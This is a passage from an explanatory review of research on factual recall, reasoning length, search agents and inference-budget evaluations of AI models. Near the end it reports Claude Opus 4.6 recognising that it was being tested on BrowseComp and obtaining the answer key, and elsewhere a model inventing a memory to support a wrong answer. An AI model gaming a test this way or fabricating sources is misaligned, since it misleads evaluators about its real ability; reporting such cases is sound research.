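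These faults greatly affected the study's most widely shared claims, its estimates of the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the corrected analysis put it at about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, and the revised paper gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Its ranges generally extend about threefold in either direction. Only two of the models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters.

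The finding about time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with controls for the developer and the model family, with and without the scoring error, and never found a rise close to the Densing Law's rate. They point out that the law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts, so Li's result limits its scope rather than refuting it. They also have doubts about the law because it measures progress per parameter, so some of the trend may come from developers spending more compute on training small models.

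Refusals are another problem, because the test gives them no more credit than wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. Sonnet 4 may well have stored as many facts, since its lower score could reflect training to decline when unsure. Testing whether a model can produce a fact it has stored requires different experiments.

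The number of stored facts also does not measure how useful they are. The founding year of a sports club and the temperature at which a chemical mixture becomes unstable might each take 9 bits to store, but only the second would help a chemist.

### Total and active parameters

Many large models, including MiMo, use a design called mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of many parallel blocks, the experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The number of parameters used for a token, called the active parameters, largely determines how much computation that token takes. But if facts are spread across all the experts, the total number of parameters determines how many facts the model can store.

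Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token. An ordinary model with the same total number of parameters could store only 1.3 times as much knowledge.

Li's comparison of 41 existing mixture-of-experts models supports the same conclusion. Total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual scores, and active parameters explained 41%. But Sturb and LawrenceC note that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, so the active count varies too little to explain much of the difference in scores. In the first version of the study, Li also left out each model in turn and predicted its size from its score. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. The controlled experiment is therefore the stronger evidence. It means that a developer can add room for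 facts without adding much computation per token.

### Small models that excel at mathematics

If facts take up many parameters and methods take up few, a small model should be able to reason well without knowing many facts. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that matches some of the largest open models on competition mathematics but falls behind them on science questions.

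| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 87.6 |

Xu and colleagues explain this with a hypothesis much like Li's, in which reasoning compresses into a small core while broad knowledge needs many parameters. They also gave VibeThinker-3B more inference compute. The model made 32 attempts at each problem, checked five important claims in each attempt, and gave more weight to answers whose claims passed these checks. Its error rate fell from 10.7% to 4.6% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, but only from 29.8% to 27.1% on GPQA Diamond. This is consistent with mathematics being mostly compute-limited for this model and the science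 questions being mostly knowledge-limited.

Size can't be the whole explanation, however. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger, yet it scored 6 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 10 points lower on the AIME, so what the developers chose to train for also matters. GPQA Diamond is also a poor measure of recall, because it probably requires a good deal of both recall and reasoning. Xu and colleagues class it as a knowledge test, but in Li's data, scores on it rose quickly among models of the same size, as they do on reasoning tests.

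An even smaller model followed in November. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 237 billion tokens, mostly mathematical, and then on 5.5 million solutions written by VibeThinker-3B. It scored 94.0% on AIME 2026. Its developers warn that it may misread a request that isn't about mathematics, or solve a loosely related mathematical problem instead, and that it may struggle with knowledge of the mathematical literature. They tested it only on mathematics, so these results don't show how far its factual recall lags behind.

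*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning may need to add very little new information to a model. A Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, after reinforcement learning trained just 13 adjustable numbers. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, enough to store only 23 of the 9-bit facts in the earlier example. Training on worked solutions instead required changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score.

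The 13 numbers are too few to encode how to do arithmetic, so they presumably brought out methods that the model had already learned in pretraining. A model's performance before such training can therefore be a poor guide to what its parameters already hold. The result does not mean that reasoning needs only 13 parameters, because the other 8 billion still did most of the computation. Someone with access to the weights could make a change this small without any new pretraining, but someone who can only run the model for longer could not.

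## Recall experiments in which models think longer

A model can store a fact in its parameters and still fail to produce it when asked. Closed-book tests with different amounts of thinking show how often extra computation helps the model recall such facts. Researchers in Singapore found that longer thinking barely improves factual accuracy, while researchers at Google found that thinking recovers around half of the stored facts that a model cannot otherwise produce. These results seem to conflict, but the two groups compared different amounts of thinking and asked about different facts.

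### Accuracy as thinking gets longer

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions, without search or other tools. Of these questions, 800 came from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers things ordinary users want to know. The other 824 came from FRAMES, where each answer requires several facts. One FRAMES question is which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

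The researchers made the models think longer by raising the effort setting or token budget on models that had one. For the rest, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". Another model then graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

Accuracy stayed nearly flat for most models when they thought longer. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points from thinking nearly three times as long. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model with public weights, gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort. High effort more than doubled their token use again but didn't improve their accuracy further.

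Google's two Gemini 2.5 models were the exceptions. Both gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as their budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048. The smallest budgets often ran out before the models finished reasoning.

Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by over 15 percentage points when its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The increase was 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

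To find out why, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same question at different levels of effort. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers at high effort, but in 93% of the cases where it stopped being wrong, it declined to answer instead of giving the right answer. The information bound doesn't determine whether longer thinking makes models attempt more questions, and in these tests some attempted more and others fewer.

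One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. The correct answer was 1993. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011 and 2012, then declined to answer. At high effort, it answered 2005 and wrote that it remembered seeing the year on the society's website.

Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, in which a model invents details that support its first guess. They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This is weak evidence that the model settled on an answer sooner at high effort, because the high-effort reasoning was over eight times as long and the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens.

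By contrast, parallel attempts reduced wrong answers in all five of the models tested this way. Each model answered every question up to 15 times, and the researchers took its most common response. Wrong answers fell mostly because that response was more often "I don't know." Accuracy again changed little. o3-mini's accuracy did not improve with 15 times as many tokens, and the largest gain on SimpleQA was about 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

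Longer thinking does not always produce more false statements. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests what models write about things that do not exist, found that reasoning models invented more than other models. But gpt-oss-20b invented less at medium effort than at low effort. The test was limited because this model often reached the maximum number of tokens before it finished at medium and high effort.

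### Telling storage from recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures of storage from failures of recall in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Their test, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each fact. Every model answered each question eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off, which produced more than four million graded responses.

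To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers recreate the text in which the fact probably appeared during pretraining. According to one Wikipedia article, for example, three former members of the band Friends Again formed a new band, Love and Money, with the bassist Bobby Paterson. In one version of the test, the model gets the article's opening up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same passage followed by a question about who the bassist was. The researchers turn thinking off in both versions so that the model is less likely to work out the answer from other facts.

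To test recall, the researchers remove the passage and ask four questions. Two ask, in different words, for the bassist's name. The other two reverse the fact and ask which band Bobby Paterson formed with members of Friends Again.

For each question $q$, let $c_q$ be the number of correct responses and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. The question's grade is

$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

A model encodes a fact if $g(q)>0.5$ on at least one of the two passage tasks. It knows the fact if $g(q)>0.5$ on all four recall questions. Each fact then gets one of five profiles:

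- encoded, and known without thinking
- encoded, but known only with thinking
- encoded, but not known even with thinking
- neither encoded nor known
- not encoded, but known with thinking, perhaps by inference from other facts

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking they could not recall 25–33% of them, and even with thinking they missed 11–12%. For example, out of 1,000 facts, such a model might encode 960 and recall 660 without thinking. Thinking would let it recall another 180, leaving 120 that it had encoded but still could not recall.

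Among models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall without thinking, and at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded. This difference is the main evidence that thinking helps models find stored facts. Inference could explain part of the difference, since a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. But each question asks for a single fact and seldom requires several steps.

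Larger models mostly improved at storing facts. In Google's Gemma 3 series, the share of facts the model had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall failures did not fall in the same way and made up a growing share of the errors.

Recall was hardest for rare facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 85% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63% of the rare ones. Thinking added 11 points for the popular facts and 20 for the rare ones. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model, but the difference mostly disappeared when the model only had to pick the answer from a list.

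The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger than a single test would, because a model needs only one success to count as encoding a fact but four to count as knowing it. The larger models failed only the reversed questions for 40–50% of the facts they were counted as not knowing. A user who asked about those facts directly would usually have got the right answer. The passage could also help a model guess, although the researchers chose answers they considered hard to guess.

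The 95–98% figure also applies only to facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which Calderon and colleagues chose because models were likely to have learned them. A model could encode nearly all of these and still lack most facts that appear once in a local archive or a specialist journal.

### What happens when a model gets the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested recall by giving models the first token of the correct answer. They compare this to giving someone the first sound of a name they cannot quite remember. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in each of 16 open models. A random first token made the models less accurate.

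The hint also gives away information. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without remembering anything. So the researchers compared the correct first token with an incorrect one that suited the same type of answer and that the model had rated about equally likely. If the hint helped only by giving away information, the model should continue from either token with similar certainty. In four models, the continuation was more certain after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models therefore had some stored information about the right answer, but often not much.

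Finding the right start without help was much harder. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and score the resulting answers itself. At least one answer was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but accuracy rose only slightly because the model usually gave its original wrong answer a better score. With more parallel attempts, the model would still have trouble choosing the correct answer.

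### Two ways that thinking helps

Recalling the name of a band's bassist involves no calculation, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) identifies two mechanisms by which it does. The experiments used models whose thinking can be switched on and off, so the parameters were the same in both conditions.

The first mechanism is hidden computation, in which processing extra tokens helps even when their text is meaningless. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. On simpler questions about people, places and works, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

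Some of that gain might come from switching the model into its thinking mode. But repeating the phrase also worked better than including it once, and those two conditions differed only in length. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then shrank at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. Filler never matched real reasoning in how often at least one of many attempts was correct.

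The second mechanism is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the wanted one easier to recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer from the list and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off, and it answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, such lists of facts helped much more than filler.

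Priming can also mislead a model, because the related facts come from its own memory and may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were right and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, which would explain much of the gap. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, so the false facts may well cause some of the wrong answers.

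Keeping only the reasoning that contained facts, all of them true, would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But checking those facts required a web search, so a closed-book model could not get this gain just by running longer.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while the main experiments by Zhao and colleagues compared more thinking with some. The Singapore group also ran the other comparison for six models. On SimpleQA it gave these results:

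| Model | Correct without thinking (%) | Correct with some thinking (%) | Wrong without thinking (%) | Wrong with some thinking (%) | Average thinking tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 477 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 | 296 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 | 192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 534 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 | 618 |
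| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 | 469 |

About 480 tokens of thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy. The share of questions it attempted rose from 45% to 56%, and the share of those attempts that were correct rose more, from 45% to 74%. With ten times as many tokens, its overall score, which combines accuracy with the reliability of its attempts, stayed about the same. Most of the benefit for recall therefore seems to come from the first few hundred tokens.

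*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b scored 45.2% on the trivia test TriviaQA without reasoning and 60.1% with it. Adding the instruction "think step-by-step" raised the score by only 1.1 more points. Reasoning helped far more with mathematics, raising the same model's score on the MATH benchmark from 25.9% to 80.9%.

How much thinking helps also depends on which facts are tested. The two Qwen3 models in the table answered about 4% of SimpleQA questions correctly with or without thinking, probably because they had not stored most of the answers. In Li's test of obscure facts, thinking helped most with questions of medium difficulty and hardly at all with the most obscure ones.

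Gekhman and colleagues tested Qwen3 models and counted a question as solved if any of up to 100 attempts was correct. By that measure, thinking nearly doubled the score of the larger Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified in some comparisons. Small models may therefore store more knowledge than one attempt shows. But the measure also counts lucky guesses, and it assumes that someone who already knows the answer will pick out the correct attempt.

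Training can also improve recall. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-20b for correct trivia answers, which raised its TriviaQA score on new questions from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its SimpleQA score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. The average length of its reasoning barely changed, so the improvement came from changes to the model's parameters rather than more inference compute.

The evidence so far suggests that turning thinking on can recover a good deal of stored knowledge, and that having the model think for longer after that adds little. But none of these studies measured which facts a model had encoded and then tested its recall of the same facts at increasing levels of effort. That experiment would show how much stored knowledge a model still fails to recall at the highest settings.

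### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with thinking on and off. Thinking corrected some wrong answers but also replaced some right answers with wrong ones, so an average gain can hide losses on particular questions.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks built so that longer reasoning would lower accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distraction was computer code, accuracy fell to about 80%. The model often considered the simple answer and then returned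 to the irrelevant details.

These questions contain everything needed to answer them, so missing knowledge cannot explain the decline. A flat or falling curve can therefore also mean that a model uses its extra computation badly.

The effect depended on the model and on how the researchers varied the length of its reasoning. When they asked for more reasoning, OpenAI's o3's accuracy stayed fairly stable on the fruit question and improved on the version with code, while DeepSeek R1 showed no clear decline on the fruit question. But when they let R1 choose its own length and compared five responses to each question, its accuracy with five distractions fell from 70% for the shortest responses to 30% for the longest. Those long responses might be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause, so the experiments that asked for more reasoning are better evidence that length itself does harm.

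Gema and colleagues found these declines in models from 2025, on tasks designed to expose them. On four standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. In another of their tasks, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant details. A few worked examples largely corrected this, so in that case a little more information helped where more computation had not.

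## Experiments that let models search

When a model has a search tool, it can spend extra computation on finding facts that its parameters do not hold.

### From one query to a search agent

In the simplest kind of retrieval, software splits a collection of documents, called the document store, into passages and scores each passage against the user's question. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Newer methods use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software puts the few highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model answers. The model receives all the outside information before it starts writing, so it can use extra tokens only to analyze the same passages.

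In a search agent, a model reasons about what to do next, takes an action and reads the result, repeating these steps until it gives an answer (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, 2026). The action is usually to send a query to a search engine, which returns links and short extracts, or to open one of the linked pages.

Suppose someone asks when the architect of a small railway station died. A single search might return a page that names the architect but gives no date. An agent can then search for the name, which it didn't have at the start. Each round of searching uses tokens and may add facts that were in neither the question nor the model's parameters. The agent can therefore use computation to gain knowledge, as long as the facts are in a source it can reach.

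*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to measure how much a model gains by searching in a loop. The researchers started from BrowseComp, a set of OpenAI questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web, and kept 830 for which people had checked that web pages supported every clue. Those pages, plus many similar but unhelpful ones, make up a fixed store of 100,195 documents. With the whole question as a single query, the best embedding method returned 14.5% of the relevant documents in its top five results. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question with the same method, getting five results each time, and found 79%. A single query had to return 1,000 results to find nearly as many.

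### The same model with and without search

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus with and without a search tool, increasing the inference compute in each case. With search, more compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

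With search, the share of questions the model attempted rose from 58% to 61%, and the share of those attempts that were correct rose from 71% to 87%, so the model improved mainly by being more accurate rather than by guessing more. The parameters and the questions were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that search made a knowledge-limited task compute-limited. But the experiment covers only one model and a store built to contain the needed evidence. The model also used the extra compute for both more searching and more thinking, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

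Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which have about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters:

| Model and effort | Searches per question, with embeddings | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with embeddings (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 1.9 | 4.1 | 13.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 13.6 | 16.4 | 29.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 23.9 | 21.1 | 34.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low | 2.2 | 9.5 | 24.9 |
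| gpt-oss-120b, medium | 9.6 | 23.7 | 37.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 18.4 | 28.7 | 42.9 |

With embeddings, the larger model gained 13 points when it made 10 searches instead of about 2, but only 5 more when it made 18. A better search method can also make up for fewer searches. The larger model did slightly better with about 2 searches using embeddings than with 10 using BM25.

Finding the relevant documents was much harder than answering questions from them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not produce a long chain of thought, answered 35.4% of the questions correctly when it had to search with embeddings and 93.5% when it was given all the relevant documents.

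### How many searches help

Agents that search more are not generally more accurate. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same tools. The most accurate, GLM 5.1, scored 74.1% with a median of 14 searches per question, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38.0% with a median of 33. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of relevant documents that a model had found by its 25th search, though six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

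Extra searches may still be useful. Hard questions probably lead to both more searches and more errors, and a model that writes poor queries needs more searches. But the returns fall quickly. Liu and colleagues estimate that the models would have kept 86–92% of their correct answers if every run had stopped after 20 searches, and at least 97% if every run had stopped after 40. These are upper estimates, because they assume that a model would give the same answer if it had to stop early.

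For five of the six models, between just over half and nearly two-thirds of the errors occurred when the model never found a document sufficient to answer the question. More or better searching might fix those errors. In the rest, the model found such a document but still didn't answer correctly.

Other tests that varied the search budget also had mixed results. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of questions about Korea, raising the budget from 10 searches to 20 lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and raised another's by 4. *DeepStress* (2026) found that accuracy generally rose with the number of tool calls allowed. Some systems soon levelled off, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at high effort improved more gradually but kept improving with larger budgets. How an agent spends its budget also matters. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5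 Pro did better at every budget when it adapted its search to the calls it had left than when it took a majority vote among separate attempts.

### How the size of the document store matters

In 2022 two systems, RETRO and Atlas, showed that fairly small models with very large document stores could beat much larger models without them. More recent experiments vary both the store and the model. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) divided 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and tested five Qwen3 models with one part, two parts and so on, retrieving once per question.

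The first 22 million pages helped most, letting the models answer 16–21% of the Google search questions that they could not answer alone. The next 22 million added 3–4 percentage points, and after about 100 million pages the researchers could no longer reliably tell further gains from chance. A larger store helped because the retrieved text contained the answer more often. When the text did contain the answer, the models used it no better than they had with a smaller store.

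In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their own models, with 30 million to 3 billion parameters, so they knew exactly what text each had seen. They measured how much retrieval raised the probability a model gave to the correct answer. A retrieval store with one token per model parameter typically provided 91% of the largest gain they observed in tests of stores up to 20 times that size.

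They also filled the store with text from the model's own training data. For models of 728 million parameters and above, this provided 72–92% of the gain from new text. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore came from text that the model had already seen but had not stored or could not recall. Models of this size can store few facts, so the share may differ for the largest models.

Retrieval can also improve scores on tests that call for reasoning. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave models of 8 to 70 billion parameters a store covering much of the web. A simple retrieval step, with no search loop, produced relative gains of 14% on GPQA and 19% on the MATH benchmark. Computation is therefore not the only limit on how well models of this size do on those tests.

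A larger store also contains more misleading passages. In *FormBench* (2026), a test of patent search, an OpenAI embedding model's score for ranking the right passages fell from 0.50 to 0.24 (out of 1) as distracting passages increased from about 23,000 to 749,000. When Chen and colleagues expanded their store to nearly 10 million documents, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with embeddings fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. Their original store already contained the evidence for every question, so the new documents could add little. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, by contrast, the new pages often contained answers that the smaller store lacked.

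### Search in place of a larger model

Search can make up for some of the difference in size between models. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model with 44 million pages got 32.3% of the Google questions exactly right, while an 8-billion-parameter model with 22 million pages got 30.2%. When both had all 264 million pages, the larger model was slightly ahead, with 35.8% to 34.9%. Searching more often can also help a smaller model. On BrowseComp-Plus, gpt-oss-20b at high effort beat gpt-oss-120b at low effort by 10 points, but it made about 11 times as many searches.

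The substitution works less well when the model has to direct the search itself. Given all the relevant documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, 10 points behind GPT-4.1. When both models had to search with embeddings, it was 25 points behind. Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, despite being instructed to use the search tool.

Some small models often answer questions wrongly even when they are given the right passage. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model passages containing the correct answers to questions it had answered wrongly. The model then got 14.6% of them right, or about 21% with more lenient grading. Adding passages also made it fail 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without them.

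These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter and chose passages that contained the words of the answer but did not necessarily support it. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) is more positive. It finds that small models with well-designed retrieval can approach larger systems on questions that call for cited answers, but that model size still matters for the quality of reasoning, especially on complex questions.

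### Expert questions with and without tools

Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch, a search agent with public weights, on medical questions with its search tool on and off. Search raised its score from 28% to 41% on MedXpertQA, a test of expert knowledge, and from 15% to 25% on the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 89% without search, and search added only 2 points.

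The gain also varies with the model and the kind of question. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured how often at least one of four attempts was correct, with and without tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 6 to 9 points for three recent models. On BrowseComp, they added 49 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 29 for MiniMax M2.5. A likely reason is that BrowseComp mostly tests whether a model can find facts, while many exam questions remain difficult after the model looks up the relevant facts.

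#### When the answers are online

Some of these gains may come from finding the test's answers online. People often republish test questions on study sites, forums and code repositories, and an agent may find them during an ordinary search. A high score is then weak evidence of how well the agent would do on a new problem with no published answer.

Wang and colleagues searched the records of the agent Tongyi DeepResearch for pages that contained both a question and its answer. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the agent found such a page for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 19% just before it found the answer to 79% just after. They estimate that leaked answers raised overall scores by at most 4% across the tests they studied, so leaks probably explain only part of the benefit of search.

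Frequent leaks don't always inflate a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 licensing-exam questions, but it scored 97% with search off and 99% with it on. Restricting the sources may not prevent leaks. Valyu, an agent that seems to use curated medical sources, found no leaked answers to those 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on another test, whose questions came from articles in the medical database PubMed.

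A capable agent may also deliberately look for a test's answer key. The Decoder reports that in 2 of BrowseComp's 1,266 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answer key. Anthropic later flagged 11 improper solutions in a version of the test that used several agents. When it removed the leaks and reran those problems, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A fixed document store like the one in BrowseComp-Plus largely avoids this problem, because the agent cannot search the rest of the web.

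### What search cannot supply

Search can only return what someone has recorded and made available, so it cannot provide unwritten laboratory skills, the outcomes of future events or the results of experiments nobody has done.

A model also needs some knowledge to search well. A doctor who recognises a rare pattern of symptoms can search for the disease by name, while someone else might search for each symptom and get thousands of irrelevant pages. *LiveBrowseComp* traced the sources of agents' queries and found that more than half relied on ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved material.

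One benchmark tests how agents perform when they know less, using 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before they were written. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored 28–43%, 14 to 36 points below their scores on BrowseComp. People using web search solved about 30% of the questions on each test, so the new questions do not seem harder to search for. The models probably did better on BrowseComp partly because they could guess an answer from memory and then check it.

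Judging sources takes background knowledge too. In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every document that supported the right answer from the BrowseComp-Plus store and left the misleading ones. On average, six models answered 26.1% of the questions without any tools, counting the best of four attempts, but only 6.2% when they searched this store. Some of the fall may reflect reasonable caution, since a model might decline to give a guess it finds no support for. But if the models had recognised that the documents were unhelpful and relied on what they already knew, they could have done about as well as without searching.

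## Token-budget experiments in software, mathematics and medicine

Most practical tasks combine recalling facts with working things out, so recall and search experiments can't show how much a larger token budget will help with them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tested this directly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that raising budgets above their usual level added about 12 percentage points in mathematics and on expert academic questions, but very little in software engineering and medicine. The usual budgets differed greatly between these fields, which makes the figures easy to misread.

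### How the institute ran its tests

The researchers tested three generations of models from each of two companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, with 12 very hard mathematics problems
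- HealthBench, with 100 difficult conversations about health, where physicians wrote the marking criteria
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert questions, none of them multiple choice

The models could run programs on the first three benchmarks, but had no tools on HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam.

Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, including both what the model read and what it wrote. When the text of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one it was prompted to refine that answer or try a substantially different approach. The attempt ended early if the model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row.

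Every model made ten attempts at every task, for about 24,000 attempts in all. In five of the ten, the model learned only that the system had saved its answer. In the other five, it learned whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended once it gave a correct answer. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, this feedback was the number of points scored out of the maximum.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

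McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their largest budgets with scores at budgets typical of published evaluations. The gains below are in points, averaged across the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback | Average gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
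| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about 1.4 extra problems per model. The problems also come from the public part of the benchmark, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

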